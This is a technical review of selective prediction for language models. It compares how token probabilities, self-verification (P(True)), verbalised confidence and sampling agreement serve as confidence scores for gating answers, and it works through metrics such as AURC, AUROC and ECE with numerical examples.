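# When to trust a language model's answer: logit confidence, Monte Carlo dropout and learned calibrators compared

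## How a gate decides whether to release an answer

Selective prediction lets a machine learning system withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. It is useful for language models, which write text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another, because they can produce false statements as fluently as true ones. The model first answers the question. Some procedure then gives the answer a confidence score, a number that should be higher when the answer is right. A gate releases the answer if the score meets a threshold.

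When an answer fails the test, the system may show the user "I don't know", hand the question to a person, or send it to a stronger and more expensive model. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) studied the last option in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* by training small models to decide which questions to hand on. The gate works the same way whether the score comes from the model's own token probabilities, a second question put to the model, random perturbation of the network, or a small predictor fitted on answers that people have marked right or wrong.

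### The reject option

The idea comes from machines that read cheques. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published a design for reading numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents. A read head turned the shape of each magnetised character into an electrical signal, which worn print or equipment noise could make ambiguous. Chow remarked that mistaking a 4 for an asterisk may do less harm than mistaking it for a 9, so the design assigned a penalty to every outcome, including refusing to read. The machine had one channel for each possible character and one for rejection. It calculated how well the signal fitted each character, weighted the results by the penalties, and chose the option with the lowest expected penalty. Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints the paper and its 1970 sequel.

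Chow's 1970 paper, written at IBM, states the rule more compactly. The system accepts the most probable character when its probability is at least 1 − t, and otherwise rejects the pattern and sends it for rescanning or manual inspection. The paper also quantifies the tradeoff between errors and rejections. A pattern exactly at the threshold has a probability t of being misread, so at t = 0.1 every ten further rejections prevent about one error and discard nine correct readings. Early rejections discard few correct readings for each error they prevent, and later ones discard more and more.

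Chow's proof assumes that the true probabilities are known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. This limitation applies to language models because every score is an estimate of the true chance that an answer is right.

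El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the reject option its current name, selective classification, and started from a different question: what can a system guarantee when it has only a finite sample to learn from? Their selective classifier combines a classifier with a selection function that accepts or rejects each case. It is judged by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its risk, the average loss on those answers. In the simplest scoring, risk is the share of answers that are wrong. An engineer might then ask for an error rate below 2% and as much coverage as that limit allows.

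With a target risk, there is no need to specify costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), who applied this approach to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, thought this an advantage because costs are often hard to state, such as the cost of an autopilot disengaging itself. *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener with the same objection to using costs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) formally defines the best strategy as the one with the greatest coverage among those whose risk stays within the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv also supplied a procedure for choosing the threshold with a statistical guarantee.

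Selective prediction was applied to language tasks late. In *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) tested it on 17 datasets of sentence inference, duplicate detection and question answering, and still considered it underexplored in their field. Research on large language models has since adopted the full framework. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the answering model as the predictor and the decision to abstain as the reject option, and measure both with coverage and risk.

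### A threshold from costs

Where someone can state the costs, the threshold follows from one line of algebra. Let τ (tau) be a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer loses τ, and silence earns nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected value of releasing it is

p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ.

The expected score from releasing an answer is positive exactly when p is greater than τ, so the gate should release the answer in that case and withhold it when p is below τ. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) score their systems by this rule in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. At τ = 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85, so one mistake cancels the gains from about 5.7 right answers.

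*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule for tests of language models, on a different scale. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the test requires. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (although the paper prints 2) and 9 points at t = 0.9. Chow's 1970 paper uses t differently, as the cost of a rejection minus the cost of a correct reading, divided by the cost of an error minus the cost of a correct reading. With the payoffs above, this t equals 1 − τ. The machine accepts a reading when its confidence is at least 1 − t, so the threshold is again τ.

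If a wrong answer is penalized no more than silence, the threshold τ is 0 and the best policy is to guess every time. Most tests of language models are scored this way, which has had a large influence on how models behave. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.

### Ten answers and six measures

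Suppose a model answers ten questions. The table lists its answers from most to least confident. The last two columns give the coverage and risk when the threshold equals that row's confidence.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 0.92 | right | 40% | 25% |
| 0.90 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.85 | wrong | 60% | 33% |
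| 0.80 | right | 70% | 29% |
| 0.70 | right | 80% | 25% |
| 0.60 | wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 0.50 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

With no gate, the system releases everything and 40% of its answers are wrong. A threshold of 0.90 releases the five highest-scoring answers, one of which is wrong, so coverage falls to 50% and risk to 20%. The gate in this table releases an answer whose score equals the threshold, as Geifman and El-Yaniv do. Varshney and colleagues require a score above the threshold, which would exclude the answer at 0.90 and give 40% coverage at 25% risk. Lowering a threshold usually raises the risk, but it can also reduce it. Moving from 0.95 to 0.90 releases two more answers, both right, and reduces the risk from 33% to 20%.

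Coverage and risk have to be read together. Zhang and colleagues compare two hypothetical models. The first answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Of all the questions asked, the first model answers only 0.05% incorrectly, against 8% for the second, but it also answers only 4.95% correctly, against 72%. These figures don't settle which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

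One way around this is to average the risk over every threshold. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) proposed the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) for this purpose, at a time when researchers had no agreed measure. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the foremost metric for selective classifiers. In the example, the AURC is the mean of the ten risks in the last column, 0.239, and lower is better. A confidence score that ranked all six right answers first would have an AURC of 0.113, because it would still release wrong answers from the seventh on. Random ordering would average 0.40. To compare tasks of different difficulty, Geifman and colleagues subtract the ideal value from the AURC and call the remainder excess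 AURC, which is 0.126 here.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking more directly. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Two right answers outrank the error at 0.95, four outrank the error at 0.85, and all six outrank each of the errors at 0.60 and 0.50. So 18 of the 24 pairs are in the correct order, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

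AURC and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores, while calibration concerns their values. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8. If the confidence is calibrated, about 80 of them should be right. The ten answers are poorly calibrated, with a mean confidence of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.60.

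The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins, take the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. With ten bins, the top one runs from just above 0.90 to 1 and holds four answers, with a mean confidence of 0.96 and an accuracy of 0.75. The next holds two answers, at 0.90 and 0.85, with a mean confidence of 0.875 and an accuracy of 0.50. The other four answers have a bin each. The weighted average is 0.318. This is more than the overall difference between confidence and accuracy because the right answers at 0.70 and 0.80 count as underconfident, and ECE adds errors in both directions. With a single bin, errors in opposite directions would offset each other and the result would be 0.218. The choice of bins affects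 the result, and ten answers are far too few for a serious estimate.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and it requires no bins. In the example it is 0.238, and the two wrong answers with confidences of 0.95 and 0.85 account for about two thirds of that. Terven and colleagues warn that the Brier score depends both on calibration and on how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones, so an improved score does not by itself show that calibration has improved.

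Under the cost rule, the confidence values matter as well as their order. Suppose that τ is 0.85 and the gate treats each confidence as the probability that the answer is right. The rule releases only answers with confidence above τ, which excludes the answer at exactly 0.85, so the gate releases the top five. The four right answers score 0.15 each and the wrong one scores −0.85, for a total of −0.25. Releasing all ten would have scored −2.5, so the gate helped a great deal, but releasing none would have been better still, with a score of 0. The gate scored below 0 because the five released answers had a mean confidence of 0.95 but an accuracy of only 0.80, which is less than the 0.85 needed to break even.

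### Separation and calibration

Halving every confidence turns 0.99 into 0.495 and 0.50 into 0.25. The order doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.75 and AURC at 0.239. A gate with its threshold still at 0.90 would release nothing, but at 0.45 it would release the same five answers as before, with the same single error. The model goes from overconfident to underconfident, because its mean confidence is now 0.41 and its accuracy is still 0.60. ECE only moves from 0.318 to 0.301, because it measures the size of each gap between confidence and accuracy but not the direction. The Brier score rises slightly, to 0.246.

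Geifman and colleagues treat uncertainty estimation as two tasks, ranking answers and attaching correct probabilities to them. Success at the first is usually called separation, and success at the second is usually called calibration. A score can have either without the other. If a system gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.60, its ECE would be zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance. Its Brier score would be 0.240, almost the same as that of the original confidences.

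Yang and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to decide before answering whether it could solve a mathematics problem or should pass it on. One version, trained on explanations written by a stronger model, chose to attempt 82.4% of the problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were correct, fewer than if it had attempted every problem. A version trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct decision, got 87.8% of them right.

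### Uncertainty in the data and in the model

A low score can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the data, when the question leaves the answer open and more training would not settle it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning land lines but not saying so, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Epistemic uncertainty lies in the model, which has not learned enough to settle a question that does have an answer. The noise-free setting of El-Yaniv and Wiener has only this second kind, because every case has one correct label. Several candidate rules may still fit all the training examples, and the system refuses to answer exactly where those rules disagree. More examples eliminate more of the rules, so the remaining ones disagree on fewer cases. A gate can withhold an answer without identifying the source of uncertainty,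 but the sensible next step depends on it. An ambiguous question calls for asking the user to clarify, while a gap in the model's knowledge calls for more data or a stronger model.

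## The view that the model's own token probabilities are enough

A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary each time it chooses a token. Logit confidence means using these probabilities as a gate's confidence score. Supporters argue that the score takes almost no extra computation, needs no marked answers, and ranks right answers above wrong ones well enough that any more elaborate method has to justify the extra work.

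Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*, measured the extra computing time that Monte Carlo dropout needs. This method runs a network several times with random units switched off and combines the predictions. They used 50 runs per text but repeated only the last part of the network, to make the comparison fairer. Reading the probabilities from a single ordinary run was still about ten times faster. Dropout gave the best uncertainty estimates overall, but the plain probabilities came close and sometimes did better. The networks were text classifiers, far smaller than current language models.

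### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a language model gives each possible next token a raw score, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …).

Suppose there are only three tokens, with logits 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Only the differences between logits matter, so logits of 104, 102 and 101 would give the same probabilities. Adding one point to a token's logit multiplies its odds relative to each other token by about 2.7. Raising the first logit from 4 to 5 increases that token's probability to 0.94, and raising it to 10 increases the probability to 0.9995.

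When the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, the simplest confidence score is the highest of these probabilities, or MaxProb. Entropy is an alternative that takes account of the other options too:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when every token has an equal share. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The three tokens above have an entropy of 0.52 nats, and the maximum for three tokens is 1.10. Entropy can distinguish cases that have the same MaxProb. For example, MaxProb is 0.5 both when two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each and when one token has 0.5 and ten others have 0.05 each, but the entropy is 0.69 nats in the first case and 1.84 in the second.

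### Answers of several tokens

Most answers are longer than one token, and each token has its own probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. For an answer of n tokens, the joint probability is the model's probability of producing exactly that text:

joint = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Software usually returns the logarithms of the probabilities, called log probabilities. Adding these up gives the logarithm of the joint probability, as a reply in *Add scores output from TGI*, a thread on the forum of the AI company Hugging Face, explains. Two kinds of average are also common:

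arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

geometric mean = joint^(1/n).

The geometric mean is also known as the length-normalised probability. It is the exponential of the average log probability.

An answer whose four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.30 has a joint probability of 0.29, an arithmetic mean of 0.82 and a geometric mean of 0.73. The 0.30 token could be the only one that matters. For example, in a sentence that gives the year of a treaty, the words around the year may be nearly certain whatever the year is. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which a few critical tokens largely determine whether a response is reliable.

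| Token probabilities | Joint | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three at 0.99, one at 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| four at 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| nineteen at 0.99, one at 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| one hundred at 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

One weak token lowers the joint probability sharply, but four mediocre tokens lower it by almost the same amount. The joint probability also shrinks with length, so a hundred-token answer with no weak token scores 0.37 and would be withheld at a threshold of 0.5. The geometric mean corrects for length, but a weak token affects it less as the answer grows. With nineteen strong tokens around the weak one, the score is still 0.93. The arithmetic mean is even less sensitive to a weak token. The lowest token probability reveals a weak token at any length, but it also drops when the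 model splits probability between two harmless words.

Averaging can hide a high entropy at one token in the same way. Suppose each strong token in the four-token answer has a single rival with a probability of 0.01, and the weak one has seven rivals with 0.10 each. The entropy is 0.06 at each strong token and 1.97 at the weak one, for an average of 0.54. A gate meant to catch one doubtful name or date should use the highest entropy as well as the average.

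### How well the probabilities rank answers

The standard reference for MaxProb is *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), by Hendrycks and Gimpel. They trained classifiers on images and text and measured how well the highest softmax probability separated correct predictions from incorrect ones. The AUROC was 0.97 for handwritten digits, 0.93 and 0.87 for two sets of colour photographs, 0.82 for film reviews, and between 0.89 and 0.91 for sorting news stories and newsgroup posts by topic. They presented the method as a baseline and beat it themselves on some tasks. In 2021, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* still called it "nontrivial to surpass" for detecting inputs unlike the training data.

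Those classifiers were tiny by later standards. Chat models are also trained to follow instructions after they have learned to predict text, and this can distort their probabilities. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested whether the probabilities still rank right answers above wrong ones. They put about 21,000 multiple-choice questions to 14 chat models, in two phrasings, asked for only the letter of the answer, and recorded its probability. Most models were clearly overconfident, but in most the probability still tended to be higher when the answer was right. The table shows results for half of the models, averaged over five sets of questions.

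| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

Across the 14 models, AUROC rose with accuracy (correlation 0.83). The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which could easily be chance with so few models. Plaut and colleagues concluded that better models should rank their answers better but won't necessarily be better calibrated. SOLAR and Mixtral were exceptions to the trend, about as accurate as GPT-3.5 Turbo but much worse at ranking their answers. These models are now old, and the result is best read as evidence that chat training does not destroy the signal in token probabilities.

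The claim that logit confidence needs no marked answers holds for ranking answers, but setting a threshold requires some if the probabilities are miscalibrated. In the same experiments, Plaut and colleagues chose each model's threshold from only 20 marked questions. They gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −2 for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only if the probability of being right is above two thirds. Per 100 questions, abstaining below the threshold raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 1.7 to 27.0, Llama 3 70B's from 35.2 to 46.5 and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. Using ten marked questions gave much worse results than using 20, though still better than never abstaining. When a wrong answer lost only 1 point, GPT-4 Turbo gained just 0.3. An accurate model makes few errors to withhold, and a threshold also withholds some right answers.

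*Reinforcement Inference* (Sun, 2026) reports a similar pattern in DeepSeek-v3.2, a much larger open-weight model. The model answered 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with ten options each, and got 60.7% right. The mean entropy over the ten letters was 0.84 nats on right answers and 1.57 on wrong ones, and the mean top probability was 0.55 on right answers and 0.25 on wrong ones. The two groups overlapped considerably, with a standard deviation in top probability of 0.35 among right answers and 0.21 among wrong ones.

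Sun used entropy and top probability to decide which questions to ask again. The rule accepted 4,685 first answers, of which 89% were right, and flagged 7,347, of which 43% were right. Used as a gate, it would have answered 39% of the questions and reduced the error rate among the answers given from 39% to 11%. It would have withheld 89% of the wrong answers, but also 43% of the right ones. Using "accepted" or "flagged" as the only score would give an AUROC of 0.73.

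Sun's figures may not describe ordinary token probabilities. Entropy is always at least −ln(MaxProb), and the two are equal only when all options with nonzero probability are equally likely. For the right answers, Sun's mean entropy equals the mean of −ln p for the correct letter to six decimal places, and the standard deviations match too. If the calculations follow the stated formulas, the options must have been exactly tied, with two letters at one half, three at one third and so on. Softmax almost never produces exact ties. Sun's 16 pairs of thresholds also produced only three different shares of flagged questions, which suggests that the top probability took only a few values.

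Only 14% of the first answers were right in history and 16% in law, where guessing would give 10%, yet a second attempt raised these figures to 75% and 66%. A problem with the format of the first answers would explain this better than a lack of knowledge. Sun's score did flag bad answers, but the result is weak evidence that graded token probabilities rank a current model's answers well. The procedure also worked much less well on Qwen3 30B, a smaller model, where about 80% of the accepted answers and 73% of the flagged ones were right.

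### Saturation near 1

Softmax uses exponentials, so it turns modest leads in the logits into probabilities close to 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel raised this objection to their own baseline. Their digit classifier gave its wrong answers an average probability of 0.86, and when they fed it random noise, the average was 0.91. Reading these numbers as chances of being right would be badly misleading.

The objection concerns the values of the scores more than their order. The classifier that gave its errors an average score of 0.86 still had an AUROC of 0.97, because its right answers usually scored higher. Its probabilities also distinguished noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90. A gate can therefore use inflated scores if its threshold suits them. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a number fitted on answers already marked right or wrong, can also lower the scores.

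Saturation causes a problem when software rounds the scores. With a single rival token, a lead of 8 in the logits gives a probability of 0.9997 and a lead of 10 gives 0.99995. Both round to 1.00 at two decimals, so the gate can no longer rank them. Using the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), avoids this because it recovers the leads of 8 and 10. An error with a lead of 10 will still pass any workable threshold.

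### Several right answers

An answer can also have a low probability because the model splits probability among several good answers. Suppose a model asked for the largest city in the United States gives 0.40 to "New York City", 0.35 to "NYC" and 0.20 to "New York". The right city gets 0.95 in total, but the top answer gets only 0.40. If the same model gives 0.60 to a wrong answer on another question, a system that releases only answers scoring above 0.5 will withhold the right answer and release the wrong one.

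Ma and colleagues asked Llama 2 to name a president. The most probable first word, "Barack", had a probability of only 0.377, because many other names were equally acceptable. The model's answer to a question about the future of the universe, which physics has not settled, got a high probability. They attribute this difference to the model having learned many presidents but only one hypothesis about the universe. Confidence scores based on these probabilities would favour the speculative answer over the safe one.

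The LogTokU paper faults softmax for discarding the overall size of the logits. Logits of 20 and 18 give the same probabilities as logits of 30 and 28 (0.88 and 0.12), although the paper takes larger logits to indicate that the model was trained on more relevant examples. LogTokU instead treats the highest logits at each token as amounts of evidence. It interprets several high logits as a sign that the model has learned more than one suitable continuation, and uniformly low logits as a sign that it lacks knowledge. The method needs only one run of the model, so it keeps the main advantage of logit confidence.

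The argument for reading logits as evidence has a gap, because the standard training loss depends only on the probabilities and so stays the same if every logit rises by 10. Ma and colleagues rewrite the loss as a sum in which one term penalises large logits, but the other terms must cancel that penalty when all the logits rise together. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the size of the logits carries useful information. Plaut and colleagues tried the simplest score, the highest raw logit, and it ranked answers worse than MaxProb in 10 of the 12 models for which they had logits. However, each of their questions had one correct letter, so they did not test the situation LogTokU was designed for.

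Defenders of the plain probability have simpler remedies. Multiple-choice questions remove the problem of wording, and asking for a short answer in a fixed form reduces it. Another remedy, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures the uncertainty over the groups. This takes extra computation because the model must run several times. For open questions with many acceptable answers, the objection still applies.

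### Likely text that is false

A token probability measures how likely a token is to come next, so a model trained on many repetitions of a popular misconception may repeat it with high probability. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the last token may be nearly certain because the preceding text has stated the conclusion, whether or not it is correct.

Plaut and colleagues' results give some idea of how much token probabilities suffer as a guide to correctness when models assign high probability to falsehoods. On TruthfulQA, one of their five question sets, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods, the average AUROC was 0.666. It was 0.719 on ARC-Challenge, where the models were also much more accurate. The lowest average, 0.579, came from WinoGrande, which tests the interpretation of ambiguous pronouns and doesn't involve popular myths, though GPT-4 Turbo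 still reached 0.777 on it. Likely falsehoods make the probabilities worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, but the ranking remains informative. The correlation between AUROC and accuracy suggests that this is because more capable models more often assign the highest probability to the true answer.

### Which interfaces return the probabilities

Developers can use logit confidence only if they can see the model's token probabilities, and access to them has narrowed. With OpenAI's GPT-6 models, access depends on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless the effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that setting, so logit confidence is unavailable for both. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna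 do offer it, so developers can still use logit confidence for answers these models give without reasoning first.

OpenAI's API reference lists a setting that returns log probabilities with each message, but a documented setting may still fail in use. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, an OpenAI forum thread, developers tested it on models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. All of them returned the log probability of the chosen token, but several gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. Entropy needs those alternatives, while MaxProb needs only the chosen token if the model always picks the most likely one.

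Google added log probabilities to Gemini and then withdrew them from newer models. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced the feature for developers who use Gemini through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a 2026 post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash no longer returned log probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. A reply said that this was intended and applied to all 3.x models. Another user had earlier reported, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that requests that had worked until that day began to fail with a message that the model did not support log probabilities. Google Cloud's Japanese guide to text generation settings, *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, covers temperature, penalties and random seeds but not log probabilities.

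Models with public weights are the safer choice for this kind of gate. Sun obtained log probabilities for 20 alternatives at each token from DeepSeek-v3.2's commercial interface. Organisations can also run such models on their own machines with software such as Hugging Face's TGI, which returns the log probability of each generated token and, on request, those of the leading alternatives. TGI does not return raw logits, so a method like LogTokU requires direct access to the model's output layer.

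## The view that the model should be asked again

A system can ask the model whether its answer is correct instead of inferring this from token probabilities. In self-verification, the system asks this question in a new prompt that includes the answer.

Supporters argue that judging an answer is a different task from producing one, and sometimes an easier one. Someone who cannot solve an equation may still be able to substitute a proposed solution and see that it fails. A judgement also takes a single word, however long the answer was, so its probability doesn't shrink with the answer's length as joint probability does. The model can also call both "NYC" and "New York City" true, rather than splitting probability between them.

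*Beyond Calibration* (2026) offers some support for asking again. It compared the confidence models stated before and after solving a problem, and the later figure usually separated right answers from wrong ones better. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.500 to 0.791. The gain was modest for factual recall, where an answer contains little working to check. The comparison shows that having a finished answer helps a model judge whether it is right, but not that this judgement is more reliable than a token probability.

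One objection to asking the model again is that it has the same gaps in its knowledge when it checks an answer as when it generated it. A model that has learned a popular falsehood will probably label it true when asked again.

### From an answer to P(True)

The usual form of self-verification is P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. The model first answers the question as usual. Software then puts the question and answer into a new prompt that ends where "True" or "False" should come next. The software runs the model once on this prompt and reads the logits for the next token, without generating any text.

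A vocabulary usually contains several tokens for each word, such as "True" with and without a space in front. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, pools them by adding up the exponentials of their logits:

ℓ(True) = ln(sum of exp(z) over the versions of "True")

P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(False) − ℓ(True))).

Suppose two versions of "True" have logits of 3 and 1, and two versions of "False" have logits of 2 each. The exponentials add up to 22.8 for "True" and 14.8 for "False", so P(True) is 22.8/37.6, or 0.61. Using only the first version of each word would give 0.73.

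The formula ignores every other token, so P(True) would still look like an ordinary score if the model gave nearly all its probability to "The" because it was about to write a sentence. The method also needs token probabilities, so, like logit confidence, it cannot be used with closed interfaces that hide them.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own proposed answer being true. They had found that larger models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format. Asking a model to propose an answer and then evaluate it turned an open question into a true/false one. The results were encouraging, especially for larger models, and improved further when the model saw many of its own sampled answers before judging one. The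 team also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before proposing any. These predictions carried over partly to new tasks but were poorly calibrated there.

### Confidence in words and agreement among samples

A simpler request is for the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or a phrase. This works through any interface, because the software reads only text. But models tend to repeat a few high values, and a gate cannot rank answers that all have the same score. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, found that 80.7% of the readable confidence statements from twelve models were at the maximum, whether or not the answer was right. They found no readable confidence statement in 9.6% of responses.

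To measure sampling agreement, the software asks the model the same question several times instead of asking it for a judgement, with enough randomness for the answers to vary, and measures how similar the answers are. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) averages the similarity over pairs of responses. This measure is unreliable when a model keeps repeating the same wrong answer.

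Semantic entropy, the remedy for split probability mentioned earlier, is a measure of agreement that ignores wording. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) add up the likelihoods of sampled answers that share a meaning and calculate the entropy of the totals. In the earlier example, the three names for New York had probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.20. If "Los Angeles" has the remaining 0.05, the entropy over the four wordings is 1.21 nats. Grouping the three names gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the entropy falls to 0.20 nats. Two answers usually go in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by another language model. Ten samples plus the original answer require eleven runs of the model being tested.

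Good agreement scores do not guarantee better answers. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, tested Qwen2.5-3B with a verifier that reworded the prompt three times and counted how often the same answer came back. The score had an AUROC of 0.990, but every outcome was the same as without the verifier, and the system made 4.32 times as many calls to the model. It replaced low-scoring answers with new samples, which helps only if the new answer is right. A gate that withholds the answer avoids that problem. Sethi's larger trial, on a DeepSeek model, was uninformative about arithmetic problems because the verifiers replaced none of the 60 answers.

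### Self-verification against two plain likelihoods

Phalod tested whether P(True) justifies its extra pass, using five open models with between 1.1 and 8 billion parameters. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Phalod scored each answer option by the log-likelihood of its full text, either averaged over its tokens or summed, rather than having the models write answers. A softmax converted the scores into probabilities. The option with the highest probability was taken as the model's answer, and that probability as its confidence. Phalod computed P(True) for the answer selected by the averaged log-likelihood. The table gives the AUROC of each score with the default verification prompt.

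| Questions | Model | Accuracy (averaged) | Averaged likelihood | P(True) | Summed likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Phi-2 | 53.4% | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 |
| ARC | Qwen-1.5B | 49.2% | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 |
| ARC | Qwen-7B | 60.2% | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 |
| ARC | TinyLlama-1.1B | 27.9% | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 |
| ARC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 27.8% | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 |
| TruthfulQA | Phi-2 | 46.8% | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
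| TruthfulQA | Qwen-1.5B | 43.9% | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen-7B | 52.9% | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| TruthfulQA | TinyLlama-1.1B | 26.5% | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 40.1% | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

On ARC, self-verification raised Qwen-7B's AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886, and Phi-2 and Qwen-1.5B gained about 0.21 each. On TruthfulQA, it clearly helped only Qwen-7B. TinyLlama's AUROC of 0.363 means that a random wrong answer scored higher than a random right one 64% of the time, so a gate would have done better with the score reversed. The difference between the two benchmarks fits the idea that a model can detect a slip in reasoning more easily than a misconception, although Phalod warns that the two sets of questions differ in other ways too.

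Phalod also tried a second verification prompt, which changed only the opening sentence and presented the task as an audit. On ARC, this changed AUROC by at most 0.026. On TruthfulQA, it raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620, moving it from below averaged likelihood to slightly above it.

Averaged likelihood is a weak baseline because it brings the options' scores closer together and makes them depend on the options' length. Suppose two options of five tokens each have total log-likelihoods of −5 and −10. Softmax gives the better one a probability of 0.99 from the totals but only 0.73 from the averages, −1 and −2. With ten tokens each and the same totals, the averages would give 0.62. On ARC, averaged likelihood ranked answers barely better than chance, whereas the older chat models that Plaut and colleagues tested averaged 0.719 there with the probability of a single letter.

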